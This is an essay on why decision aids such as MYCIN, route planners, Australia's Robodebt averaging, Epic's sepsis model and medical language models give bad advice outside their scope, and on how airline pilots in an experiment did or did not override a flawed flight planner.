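# Brittle Decision Aids: How Incomplete Data and Simplified Models Produce Bad Advice, and When Users Must Reject It

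## What decision aids are and why a person is kept in charge of them

A decision aid is a system that recommends a judgment or an action to a person, who then makes the final decision. Doctors use such systems to choose drugs and airlines use them to plan routes, but the most familiar example is the navigation app in a car. Suppose a driver asks for the quickest way home at six in the evening, and the app recommends a bridge because its map shows the bridge as open and its traffic data show almost no cars on the approach. That morning, however, the driver passed a sign saying that the bridge would close at five for resurfacing. The bridge is the best route according to the app's data, but the driver has information that it is closed, and the approach is probably empty because other people read the sign too.

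The app's advice fails, even though its arithmetic is correct, because one more fact can overturn an ordinary practical conclusion. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, explained how this differs from mathematical proof in *Common Sense Reasoning*, part of a 1984 lecture. In deductive logic, whatever follows from a set of assumptions still follows when more assumptions are added, a property logicians call monotonicity. Everyday reasoning lacks this property. If you know that McCarthy has a car, you may conclude that it is a good idea to ask him for a ride. If you then learn that the car is in for repair, you drop the conclusion, although nothing you believed before was false. If you learn that the car will be ready in half an hour, you accept the conclusion again. A decision aid uses only the facts its designers provided for. Any other fact may reverse the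 advice, and nothing in the calculation shows that such a fact exists.

### The basic terms

Every aid uses a model of its task, made up of data about the case and assumptions about how the world behaves and what matters in it. The *scope* of an aid is the range of cases for which those data and assumptions hold. A road closure that nobody has entered in the map is outside the navigation app's scope. Designers can usually describe scope roughly (city streets, adult patients), but they can seldom define it exactly, because they would have to list everything they left out.

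*Reliability* is the share of cases in which the aid's advice is right, so a reliability figure is meaningful only for a stated set of cases. An app that finds the best route on 98 of 100 ordinary commutes is 98% reliable for those commutes, but it may be far less reliable on the night of a flood.

A user *overrides* a decision aid by deciding against its recommendation. An override is *corrective* if the advice was wrong and *detrimental* if the advice was right. *Overreliance* means accepting advice the user should have rejected, and *underreliance* means rejecting advice the user should have accepted.

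| | The advice was right | The advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The user accepted it | Correct acceptance | Overreliance |
| The user overrode it | Detrimental override (underreliance) | Corrective override |

The driver who avoids the closed bridge makes a corrective override. If rain has postponed the roadworks, the same detour is a detrimental override, and she gets home late because she trusted a sign over a map that happened to be right. At the junction, she cannot be sure which kind of override she is making. The table also shows why counting only one kind of mistake reveals little about a user, since anyone can avoid detrimental overrides by accepting all advice or avoid overreliance by rejecting all of it.

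Some decision aids, such as smoke alarms, storm forecasts and programs that mark probable tumours on scans, report a state of the world. Others recommend an action, such as taking a certain road, prescribing a drug or flying at a given altitude. A recommendation depends on a weighing of goals as well as a description of the world, and the weighing can be wrong even when the description is right.

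*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* (Smith, McCoy and colleagues) describes Diverter, a 1990 program designed to help airline pilots choose another airport when they have to divert. It scored each option on factors such as safety, weather and fuel, combined the scores, ranked the options and recommended the top one. The score did not include passengers' connecting flights, so a pilot could have a good reason to land somewhere else even if every fact in Diverter's database was correct. *Enroute Flight Planning* (Smith, Layton and McCoy, 1990) describes a smaller case in which a computer fills in the "optimal" altitudes for a route the pilot has sketched, and the pilot notices that they take the plane through unacceptable turbulence. A user checking a recommended action, unlike one checking a report, has to ask what the action is supposed to be best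 for as well as whether the information is true.

### Brittle errors and random errors

All decision aids make some random errors, for example when a sensor reading is noisy, a clerk mistypes a value, or a patient is on the borderline between two diagnoses. These errors are scattered across all the cases an aid handles. A *brittle* aid performs well in the conditions its designers foresaw but fails sharply, and often without warning, outside them, so the errors caused by brittleness cluster in the cases nobody planned for.

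The two patterns can hide behind the same number. Imagine two aids, one noisy and one brittle, each of which gives right advice in 950 of 1,000 cases. The noisy aid's 50 errors fall anywhere. The brittle aid met 960 cases of kinds its designers foresaw and got 10 of them wrong; it met 40 of kinds they did not foresee and got all 40 wrong. Overall reliability is a weighted average,

$$R = (1-u)\,R_f + u\,R_n$$

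where $u$ is the share of unforeseen cases, $R_f$ the reliability on foreseen cases and $R_n$ the reliability on unforeseen ones. For the brittle aid $u$ is 0.04, $R_f$ is about 0.99 and $R_n$ is zero, which gives 0.95. For the noisy aid $R_f$ and $R_n$ are both 0.95.

If the world changes slightly, so that unforeseen cases make up 12% of the total instead of 4%, the noisy aid stays at 95% but the brittle aid drops to about 87%, with no change to the aid itself. Its designers' tests may not reveal this drop, because people test on the cases they have thought of, and those tests measure $R_f$.

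The brittle aid is better for the user in one respect. If she could recognise the 40 strange cases and solve them herself, she would remove four fifths of the errors by overriding the aid only 4% of the time. With the noisy aid, she would have to check every case. But after months of watching the brittle aid succeed 99 times in 100, she has a fairly good reason to stop checking. Brittle errors also tend to affect many people at once. For example, a closure missing from a map sends every driver who uses that map to the same bridge.

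These are invented extremes. A real aid usually makes both kinds of error, and its advice on unforeseen cases is sometimes right by luck.

### Where the word came from

Researchers applied the word "brittle" to expert systems in the early 1980s. An expert system is a program that encodes the knowledge of specialists in a narrow field, usually as a set of if-then rules. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called such programs brittle because they were difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually gave no sign of having reached their limits.

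His main example was MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It took the physician through questions about the patient, the symptoms and the laboratory results, then recommended a course of antibiotics. McCarthy reported that, when used as intended, it scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about level with specialists. But its rules covered only bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, and did not account for the possibility that the patient might die. If a user entered that the patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing more. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before that, because the diarrhoea needs treatment as well.

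MYCIN could also fail in a much safer way. When a user entered a bacterium that doctors came to understand only after the program was finished, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, MYCIN replied "unrecognized response". Like the cholera case, this was outside the program's scope, but the physician found out immediately and could look elsewhere. A decision aid is most dangerous when it recognizes the terms of a case but lacks the knowledge to handle it, because its bad advice then looks like any other advice, as it did in the cholera case.

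Over the next few years, the emphasis of the word "brittleness" shifted. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) used it to describe how large software behaved when it met problems its builders had not foreseen. The difficulty of extending a program, half of McCarthy's definition, became a separate complaint about the labour of adding knowledge. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) then gave the image that best fits modern use, in which an expert system operates on a high plateau of competence and falls off steeply where its knowledge ends.

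Lenat and Feigenbaum conceded that human competence also has limits, but argued that it is broader and declines more gradually, because people can fall back on weaker, more general knowledge when their specific knowledge runs out. An engineer facing an unfamiliar circuit can try general electronics, then handbook data for the components, then an analogy with leaking water pipes, and finally hitting the device. A program for diagnosing skin disease has no such layers of knowledge, so in their example it might conclude that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body has measles.

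One response to this is to give programs the missing layers. Lenat's Cyc project set out to build, over a decade, a very large store of real-world facts and common sense that other programs could draw on. The other response is to rely on the user's general knowledge. In his draft *What is common sense and what programs need it* (1983), McCarthy treated this as necessary until programs had some general common sense. Until then, a human would have to use his own to determine whether a program was usable in a given situation. The user must therefore judge whether the case falls within the aid's scope, ideally before looking at the advice.

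### The person as safety valve

Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, described the general argument for keeping a person in charge and its weak point. Designers cannot anticipate every scenario that will arise while people use a system, so the typical "safety valve" is to keep a person "in the loop" to make the final decision using his or her own expertise.

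The claim about designers is hard to dispute for a real task such as replanning a flight in the air. The planner has to consider the aircraft's position, weight and fuel, the current weather, the forecast and its uncertainty, the state of the airports, the crew's hours, the passengers' connections and other traffic, and to trade safety, fuel, time and comfort against one another. Rules can also have exceptions. Smith and colleagues explain in their flight-planning report that 33,000 feet was an altitude for eastbound flights only over the continental United States, yet air traffic control might let a westbound plane use it when there was no eastbound traffic about. A program that treats the rule as fixed will miss good routes, but to allow exceptions it would need to represent when a controller would agree. Smith and colleagues conclude that for any complex real task, the model underlying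 a rule-based program or an optimiser (a program that searches for the option with the best score) is likely to be incomplete.

Fischer and Reeves (1992), in *Beyond Intelligent Interfaces*, advised designers to assume that nobody can ever fully spell out a system's background assumptions. The same reasoning applies to aids that learn from examples, including language models that give advice. Their training data may be vast, but it is finite, and a case may depend on events that happened after the data was collected.

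The argument also assumes that the person knows something the aid doesn't, as she often does. She may know a particular fact, like the driver who read the sign, or just have the general knowledge that keeps a physician from treating cholera with antibiotics alone. A member of McCarthy's audience asked which of the program, physician and patient needed common sense, and suggested that at least two did. McCarthy answered in *Common Sense Reasoning* that the physician was supposed to supply it, and that it was unclear whether MYCIN needed some too. Fischer and Reeves argued similarly for what they called cooperative systems, in which the user and the computer share the work. A classical expert system collects information from the user and returns an answer. They argued that a breakdown does less harm in a cooperative system, because a human is already taking part and can step in.

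Some people in the 1980s were unwilling to rely on the user this heavily. When McCarthy asked specialists whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN to doctors for their own computers, some saw no objection as long as someone kept the database current. Others thought the program was nowhere near usable outside experiments because it could not detect when a case was beyond its scope. McCarthy suspected that the second opinion came partly from programmers' habit of regarding their users as idiots. He had a point, since a physician who is given a drug recommendation for cholera does know about the diarrhoea. But she may not think of it when a program with an excellent record has just shown her an answer.

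A person can catch a decision aid's errors only if she can still reason independently of it, and that takes more than having separate information. The driver saw the sign that morning, but that helps only if she recalls it while looking at a route already drawn on a screen. If she starts from that route and only asks whether anything is wrong with it, she may never think of the sign. Smith and colleagues tested with airline pilots and dispatchers whether a recommendation shown early influences the user's own assessment of the situation. To the extent that this happens, the person and the aid fail on the same cases. The person is also left with the hardest cases, which the designers could not solve in advance and which come up rarely and without warning.

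So it is not enough to say that a human makes the final decision. We also need to know how a gap in the data or a simplification in the model leads to a particular piece of bad advice, and when a user should reject a recommendation, given that she may be the one who is wrong. Finally, we need to know what design can do about either problem, for instance by having the aid comment only after the user has worked out her own solution.

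## How missing data and simplifying assumptions become bad advice

Most of what a decision aid leaves out does no harm. A navigation app can give good directions without recording the colour of the houses along a route. *Weasel*, a paper by Hayes, Larson and Ravinder about a planning program for military analysts, describes brittle behaviour as what happens when a factor the system does not model affects the solution. So a gap matters when filling it would change the advice. Users cannot tell harmful gaps from harmless ones by looking at the screen.

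### Six sources of failure

Suppose a haulage company sends trucks to the other side of a mountain range every morning. One road goes over a pass and the other goes round the mountains. A route planner recommends one of them to a dispatcher. The planner can go wrong in at least six ways.

A route planner may lack a relevant variable. Suppose its data cover the length, speed limit and traffic of each road, but it has no field for the height of the load. A truck is carrying a machine that stands 4.3 metres high, and a tunnel on the pass road has a clearance of 4 metres. The planner computes both travel times correctly and recommends the pass, and the dispatcher sees nothing unusual in the route or the arrival time. A program can warn her when a field is left empty, but this one has no field for height. MYCIN's advice on cholera failed in the same way.

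In other cases the field exists but holds a false value. If rocks fall on the pass road overnight and the road authority has not yet updated its feed, the planner still reads "open" and does its usual calculation. The dispatcher has a hint that the value may be out of date if the designers chose to display the time of the last update. Users of language models often have no such hint. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) points out that outdated medical information is more common than the newest information, and that models can be biased towards what is most common in their training data. A model may then present an abandoned treatment in the same fluent prose as a current one.

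Even with complete and current facts, the planner may be optimising for the wrong goal. Suppose it minimises fuel and driving time, and today's truck is carrying eggs. It correctly recommends the pass road by that measure, but the potholes there break a tenth of the eggs. The dispatcher sees only "best route", not what the route is best for. She is still better placed to catch this problem than the rockfall, because she knows about the eggs.

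Averages cause a failure that is harder to spot. Light trucks take 90 minutes over the pass, heavy trucks take 150, and the company runs equal numbers of each. The planner compares the average, 120 minutes, with the detour, which takes every truck 130 minutes, and recommends the pass to everyone. Every heavy truck then arrives 20 minutes later than it would have by the detour. An audit of the planner's estimates would find nothing wrong, because trucks do take 120 minutes on average.

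That average also goes out of date if the company changes its fleet. Once nine trucks in ten are heavy, the true average over the pass is 144 minutes, and the planner should generally recommend the detour. But it still uses the 120 minutes its designers calculated from the old fleet. Nobody has changed the program or entered a wrong number, and the dispatcher sees the same screen that she remembers giving her good advice last year.

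### The pass and the detour

The sixth failure, treating a forecast as certain, is easiest to see with costs. Crossing the pass costs the company 100 if the pass stays open and 1,000 if it closes while the truck is on its way up. The detour costs 150 in any weather. This morning's forecast is "open", with a 20% chance of being wrong.

The planner stores "open" as a fact. It compares 100 with 150, recommends the pass and shows the dispatcher a saving of 50. If we put the chance of closure back, the average cost of choosing the pass is

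$$0.8 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 1000 = 280$$

which is 130 more than the detour. For any chance of closure $p$, the pass costs $100 + 900p$ on average, so it beats the detour only when

$$100 + 900p < 150, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p < \frac{50}{900} \approx 5.6\%.$$

The same simplification is harmless when the forecast is very good. At a 5% chance of closure, the pass costs 145 on average, slightly less than the detour's 150, so the planner's advice is correct. At 20% the advice is bad, but the dispatcher's experience will tend to support it, because the truck gets across on about 80 of every 100 such mornings and the company saves 50 each time. Over all 100 mornings, the company spends about 28,000 using the pass, when the detour would have cost 15,000. The dispatcher should therefore reject the advice every time, even though most trips over the pass turn out well.

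This calculation assumes the company cares about average cost. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost 1,000 in one day should avoid the pass even at a lower chance of closure, and one with an urgent delivery might accept a higher chance.

A real airline route planner made the same simplification. It ignored the uncertainty in weather forecasts and produced routes that Hayes and colleagues describe as fuel-optimal but unnecessarily risky. Uncertainty can also get lost when an analyst passes one program's results to another. Weasel lists the ways an enemy might have arranged its forces, based on assumptions the analyst enters. A companion program, CoRaven, estimates probabilities for some of those assumptions, such as how far forward the enemy's defence reaches. In the paper's worked example, CoRaven rates one defensive line as most likely and the next as a close second. The analyst can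 pass several of these possibilities to Weasel, but the example continues with only the most likely one. An analyst who does the same gets a systematic list of arrangements that fit one hypothesis, and the list doesn't show that another hypothesis was almost as likely.

### Robodebt: an average in place of fortnightly earnings

Australia's Robodebt scheme used an average in place of individual values on a national scale. Centrelink, the country's benefits agency, assesses entitlement fortnight by fortnight, so the timing of a recipient's earnings matters. From 2016, an automated system compared the earnings recipients had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If a recipient did not enter figures for every fortnight, the system filled the gaps with an average. Glenn (2017), who led an investigation of the system as Acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, explains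 in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* that averaging treated income as if the person had earned it at a constant rate over the whole period of employment.

Suppose a casual worker is on one employer's books all year. She works 13 fortnights and earns $2,000 in each. In the other 13 she gets no shifts, so she claims benefit and truthfully declares that she earned nothing. The benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100.

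| | Each of 13 working fortnights | Each of 13 fortnights on benefit | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 | $26,000 |
| Averaged income | $1,000 | $1,000 | $26,000 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 | $6,500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | none claimed | $50 | $650 |
| Supposed overpayment | $0 | $450 | $5,850 |

Both rows show the correct annual total, but averaging has moved $13,000 of income from the fortnights when she worked to those when she earned nothing. The reduction in the working fortnights doesn't help her because she claimed no benefit then. She receives a demand for $5,850 that she does not owe.

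Averaging can also miss a real debt. Under the same invented rules, a person who was on benefit all year and hid $1,000 of earnings in one fortnight received $450 too much. Averaged over 26 fortnights, the $1,000 becomes about $38 a fortnight, which is below the $100 allowance, so the calculation shows no debt. Glenn found that averaging favoured some people and overstated the debts of others. The department told him that it had not modelled how many debts were likely to be too high or too low.

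His case studies show how the system affected individual recipients. Mr S, a casual security guard, said he had claimed benefit only when he was not working. The system showed him the tax office's figure for his annual income, which he confirmed because it was correct. He then received a debt of $3,777.43, which fell to zero after he supplied more detail about his employment. Ms D had worked irregular hours for three employers, and her payslips reduced her debt from $2,203.24 to $332.21. Ms H had left a job in November 2010, but the tax data showed her working there for the entire financial year, so the system averaged her pay over the whole year. Her debt of $5,874.53 was also eventually reduced to zero.

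LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* reports that, according to the commission, officials had used averaging "relatively seldom" before the scheme, usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other information suggesting that the answer would be reliable. Glenn writes that under the older process, staff investigated about 20,000 of the highest-risk discrepancies a year and could demand records from employers. The department estimated 783,000 interventions for 2016–17. It stopped using its power to demand records, so recipients had to find the evidence themselves, some of it about six years old.

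The scheme had largely removed human review, so in most cases no official was deciding whether to accept a recommendation. Robodebt is therefore good evidence of what a false assumption does at scale, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how well users override a decision aid. The assumption also failed for a predictable group, people without standard full-time hours. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by a researcher who reported to the commission, notes that these people are unlikely to earn steadily throughout a year, particularly students, whose academic year straddles two tax years.

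Glenn concluded in 2017 that the debts were accurate, based on the information available to the department when it made each decision. The government stopped raising debts on averages alone in November 2019, and in 2020 it decided to reduce to zero every debt based even partly on averaging. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* concluded in 2023 that averaging, as the scheme used it, neither produced accurate results nor complied with social security law. Glenn had checked the calculation against its inputs, and a brittle aid can pass that check every time and still give bad advice.

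### A sepsis predictor in new hospitals

A predictive model learns its assumptions from past cases, so those assumptions can fail when the model is used on other patients. Sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, is hard to recognise early. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital records software, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

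Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis.

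Epic's definition of sepsis is part of the explanation. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it, which is a poor target for a tool meant to help clinicians who have not yet noticed it. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition.

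The Michigan result mixes two failures because the researchers changed both the hospital and the definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) separated them better in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* by applying one clinical definition at four American health systems. The original model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites, so location alone made a large difference. Other Epic tools show a similar pattern. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction models performed worse in outside tests than in the company's own figures, and that their performance varied a great deal.

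Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system can tune on its own past patients. In the 2026 study, which covered 227,091 hospital visits, it beat the original at every site, with AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. But the scores still do not mean the same thing everywhere. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. If Michigan copied Emory's setting, it would miss more cases, and users would not see the reason on the screen.

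The favorable results also exclude some patients. The second version's scores are unreliable in the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. The model gives no reliable warning before sepsis begins for these patients, who made up about 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan.

### Language models and incomplete patient histories

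When a patient asks a language model for advice, the patient decides which facts it receives. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) measured the effect of missing facts by giving two models, Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1, the details of medical cases a little at a time. Diagnostic accuracy rose roughly linearly as the details accumulated. A user who gives half the history should therefore expect noticeably worse advice than one who gives all of it, so it matters whether the model's stated confidence falls as well.

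*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams, asking for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. One test added increasingly strong warnings that the clinical information might be incomplete. Under the strongest warning, GPT-4o's average confidence fell from 0.91 to 0.90 and GPT-5's from 0.81 to 0.80. Mistral-7B, a small open model, answered only half the questions correctly but still reported a confidence of about 0.97.

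I would not read too much into the first two pairs of numbers, as the researchers had not actually removed any facts.

 

The warnings were false, so ignoring them did no harm, and a model's steady confidence is only weak evidence of a fault. In the second test, which gives stronger evidence, the researchers replaced the correct answer to each question with the option "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose that option 38% of the time and GPT-5 only 19%. Otherwise, the models picked an answer that was certain to be wrong. GPT-4o gave a wrong answer with high confidence on 43% of the questions, and GPT-5 did so on 19%.

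The test is still only a substitute for a real consultation. The questions kept all their clinical facts, and a good student would have noticed that the right answer was missing, but noticing gaps in a patient's history is a different task. The exam format also encourages choosing one of the listed answers, and newer models may behave differently from these five. Still, the result shows that a model can fail to detect that none of the available answers fits, and can assign high confidence to one of them anyway.

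### Why confidence can stay high when an assumption fails

A confidence score usually answers a conditional question: if the aid's data and assumptions hold for this case, how likely is the advice to be right? The user needs to know how likely it is to be right in any event. If $s$ is the chance that the case is within scope, $c$ the confidence the aid reports, and $w$ the chance that its advice is right outside its scope, then

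$$P(\text{right}) = s\,c + (1-s)\,w.$$

Suppose the aid reports 98%, and advice outside its scope is right one time in five. If the case has a 90% chance of being within scope, the advice has about a 90% chance of being right. If the chance of being within scope is only 50%, the advice has a 59% chance of being right. The aid shows 98% either way, because it computes $c$ and does not estimate $s$. The route planner is an extreme case. Because it stored "open" as a fact, it could report complete certainty that the pass is cheaper without making any error in its calculation.

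Designers often check whether an aid's confidence scores are calibrated, meaning that the aid is right in 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence. Calibration is useful, but it describes a set of cases rather than individual ones. If the brittle aid with 95% overall reliability reported 95% confidence every time, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the score would not help the user identify any of the unforeseen cases. The aid would also keep reporting 95% after such cases became more common and its reliability fell.

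Confidence can reveal a failure that affects something the aid models, such as a blurred scan or two sensors that disagree. The language-model results give some evidence of this, since GPT-5's average confidence was 0.81 on the intact questions and 0.69 with the correct answers deleted. But a missing tunnel height doesn't affect anything the aid models, so an aid that withholds its advice when confidence is low would still send the truck to the tunnel.

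A language model's stated confidence may also not match its own calculations. In the deleted-answer test, Tahermazandarani and colleagues found that Mistral-7B's stated confidence averaged almost 1, while the probability it assigned internally to its chosen answers averaged about 0.66. Displaying the internal figure would be more honest, but that figure also depends on the question as the user typed it.

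### What more data and larger models can fix

Some of the six sources can largely be fixed with more data and larger models, but the data have to be of the right kind. A faster feed from the road authority shortens the time during which the planner wrongly treats a road as open, and payslips corrected many of the Robodebt averages. However, annual totals for 783,000 people contain no more information about one person's fortnightly income than her own annual total does.

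The second sepsis model suggests that training on local cases helps when an aid moves to a new place. That model also had a new definition of sepsis and a different algorithm, so its success does not show how much the local data contributed. Epic had plenty of data for the first version, which it developed on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. More encounters with the same billing codes would mainly have made it better at predicting billing codes. Local data also come from the past, so a hospital has to test the model again when its patients or procedures change.

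Better forecasts help only if they improve enough to correct the advice. If new weather stations cut the chance of an unexpected closure from 20% to 10%, the pass still costs 190 on average and the planner still gives the wrong advice. The designers could fix the planner today, without new data, by having it use the 20% chance that forecasters already know about. More data alone won't fix an incomplete objective either. Records of past deliveries might show that dispatchers avoid the pass when they ship eggs, if somebody recorded the cargo, but the company still has to decide how much a broken egg matters compared with a litre of fuel.

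Language models help most with absent variables. They accept any fact that a user can put into words, and they draw on far more general knowledge than MYCIN had. A current model is unlikely to recommend only tetracycline for cholera, because medical texts discuss the disease's fluid loss at length. But larger, newer models are not better in every way. In the deleted-answer test, GPT-5 made far fewer confident errors than GPT-4o but chose a wrong answer more often, on 81% of questions against 62%. Models also still depend on users to supply the relevant facts. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* notes that patients' questions may be inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. A patient who does not realise that a symptom matters has no reason to mention it.

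## An experiment with airline pilots and a flawed route planner

The haulage company's planner stored a forecast as a fact and recommended a road that was too risky. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) describes an experiment in which airline pilots used a flight planner with the same flaw, and records how they dealt with its advice. People who argue for keeping a person in charge usually assume that the person will notice such a flaw. The researchers tested whether pilots' noticing it depends on how the computer offers its help.

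The pilots had to reroute an aircraft in flight because of bad weather ahead. Thirty men from eight major airlines took part, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each session lasted three hours, about half of it spent learning the software. One screen showed a map with the routes, the current weather and a one-hour forecast. The other listed fuel, arrival time and turbulence for up to four routes. The pilots thought aloud as they worked, so the researchers could record their reasons as well as their choices.

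Layton and colleagues randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three designs. In the sketching design, the pilot built a route by clicking on one navigation point after another, and the computer filled in altitudes, fuel and arrival time. The constraints design also let the pilot set the most turbulence and rain he would accept and ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits. In the automatic design, the computer displayed an alternative route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one. These pilots also had the tools from the other two designs, and the researchers told them that they could accept either route or develop their own.

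All thirty pilots worked through the same four cases in the same order. The computer's suggestion was sound in every case except the third.

### The gap between the storms

In Case 3, the pilot has just left Cheyenne, Wyoming, for San Antonio, Texas, and thunderstorms are scattered over a large area ahead. Their tops are between 28,000 and 43,000 feet, and the aircraft cannot climb above 33,000, so it cannot fly over all of them. It can go around them to the west or east, but both routes have drawbacks.

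The eastern route ran between two large, severe storm cells and very close to the forecast position of an intense one. Summer storms in Texas are volatile, and the two cells could have merged. The planner could not represent that possibility. It treated the forecast as certain, and the forecast showed a clear gap between the cells.

The planner's settings made the problem worse. The computer proposed the eastern route if a pilot asked for no turbulence and no rain, but a western one if he allowed a little of each. Since it always looked for the shortest route within the limits, the western route must have broken the strict limits somewhere. The danger in the east came from possible errors in the forecast, which no setting covered. So a pilot who asked for the smoothest possible flight was offered a route through the gap between the storms. The automatic design used those strict limits by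 default.

| Case 3 | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the eastern route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Chose another route | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Worked out more than one kind of route | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Nobody flew these routes, so "poor" is the researchers' judgment of the risk rather than an outcome. At least two of the pilots who chose the eastern route agreed with that judgment when the researchers talked to them afterwards.

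### Acceptance by default

It would be natural to suppose that the four pilots in the automatic group took whatever appeared on the screen. The last row of the table rules that out. Nine of the ten pilots in this group worked out more than one kind of route, so at least three of the four who ended up in the east had looked at an alternative in detail. (Their lead over the sketching group may owe something to the counting, since a pilot who starts with one route on his screen needs only one more.)

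One of them, Subject A9, considered an alternative and still accepted the computer's bad advice. He first compared the suggested route with the original one without looking at any weather. He then compared them on weather and sketched a western route of his own. When he checked that route for turbulence, he found a forecast of moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet over the last third of the flight, so he rejected it and took the computer's route. In the debriefing he said he would prefer the western route.

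Several others in the group did much the same. They noted the computer's suggestion, produced a western alternative, and rejected it because it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end. They had no third option in mind, so they went back to the suggestion. According to Layton and colleagues, the pilots rejected a plan on a single criterion instead of comparing it as a whole with the others, and then accepted the computer's suggestion by default.

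Rejecting options on one criterion is a common shortcut, and it does little harm if every option has to pass the tests that matter. In Case 3 the pilots applied only one test, and the eastern route was bound to pass it. The planner had selected that route because it had no forecast turbulence, so a pilot who looked up its forecast turbulence would find nothing wrong. The route was weak because the forecast might be mistaken, which the turbulence display could not show. Checking a recommendation against the data that produced it will usually favour the recommendation. The pilots needed to examine a possibility the planner's analysis had left out, such as the two cells moving closer together.

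Subject C8, who had the constraints design, made a corrective override in the same case. He asked for a route with no turbulence and no rain, and the planner gave him the eastern one. After checking it and studying the weather further, he sketched a western route, where he too found moderate turbulence near the end. He kept the route and raised the altitude of that leg. He then compared the two directions, tried a variation on his western route and studied the weather trends at length. He finally chose his first western route, knowing he might have to change it as the weather developed. A9 could also have tried a higher altitude, since the turbulence he saw reached 29,000 feet and his aircraft could fly at 33,000.

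Subject S6, the one sketching pilot who chose the eastern route, did so without a suggestion from the computer. He planned one leg at a time and never compared a complete eastern route with a complete western one. At Pueblo, Colorado, he picked the next point because it was farther from a storm on the western side. He picked the following point the same way, which led him into the gap. He was also looking at the wrong map. The storms just south of Pueblo that probably deterred him from going west were only in the forecast, and the current weather mattered more that early in the flight. He too said afterwards that the western route was clearly better. Having pilots plan the route themselves therefore did not guarantee that they would avoid the bad one.

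The researchers object to explaining any of this as "overreliance." The word accurately describes the outcome, but it suggests that the pilots trusted the computer too much and that the remedy is a warning to check its suggestions. Most of these pilots did check, so a useful warning would have to say what to check and how to compare the result with the alternatives.

### What the sketching pilots noticed

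Case 1 shows more clearly why the pilots with computer routes thought less about the forecast. The flight was from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago, and a line of thunderstorms lay across the planned route. All thirty pilots went north of the storms. Eighteen of the twenty who could get a route from the computer took the one it suggested, which passed fairly close to the storms. Only two of the ten sketching pilots chose that route, and six stayed farther north. Layton and colleagues report that a difference this large would arise by chance less than 0.4% of the time.

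The researchers trace the difference to one decision. Pilots who sketched their routes had to click on every point, and at one of them they had to choose between turning towards the destination and continuing north of the storms. To decide, they zoomed in and saw how close turning would bring them to the forecast storms. This prompted some pilots to wonder aloud what would happen if the storms moved farther north. Most pilots with a computer route looked at it on the national map, where it seemed fine, and never faced that choice.

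No pilot made a mistake in Case 1, because all of the northern routes were reasonable. The case matters because it shows that pilots who were given a route skipped the question they needed to ask in Case 3. There are two reasons for caution. First, the sketching pilots had no computer route to copy, so some difference was inevitable, although that alone would not explain why six of them kept farther from the storms. Second, the researchers had predicted in general terms that suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertainty, but they had not expected to see it in Case 1 and explained how it happened only after they had the results.

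### How strong the evidence is

People are most likely to remember this experiment's comparison of four pilots with one. In their flight-planning report on the study, Smith and colleagues wrote that one of the designs "caused four times as many pilots" to accept a poor change of route. The ratio is correct for these pilots, but "caused" is a strong word for a difference of three people.

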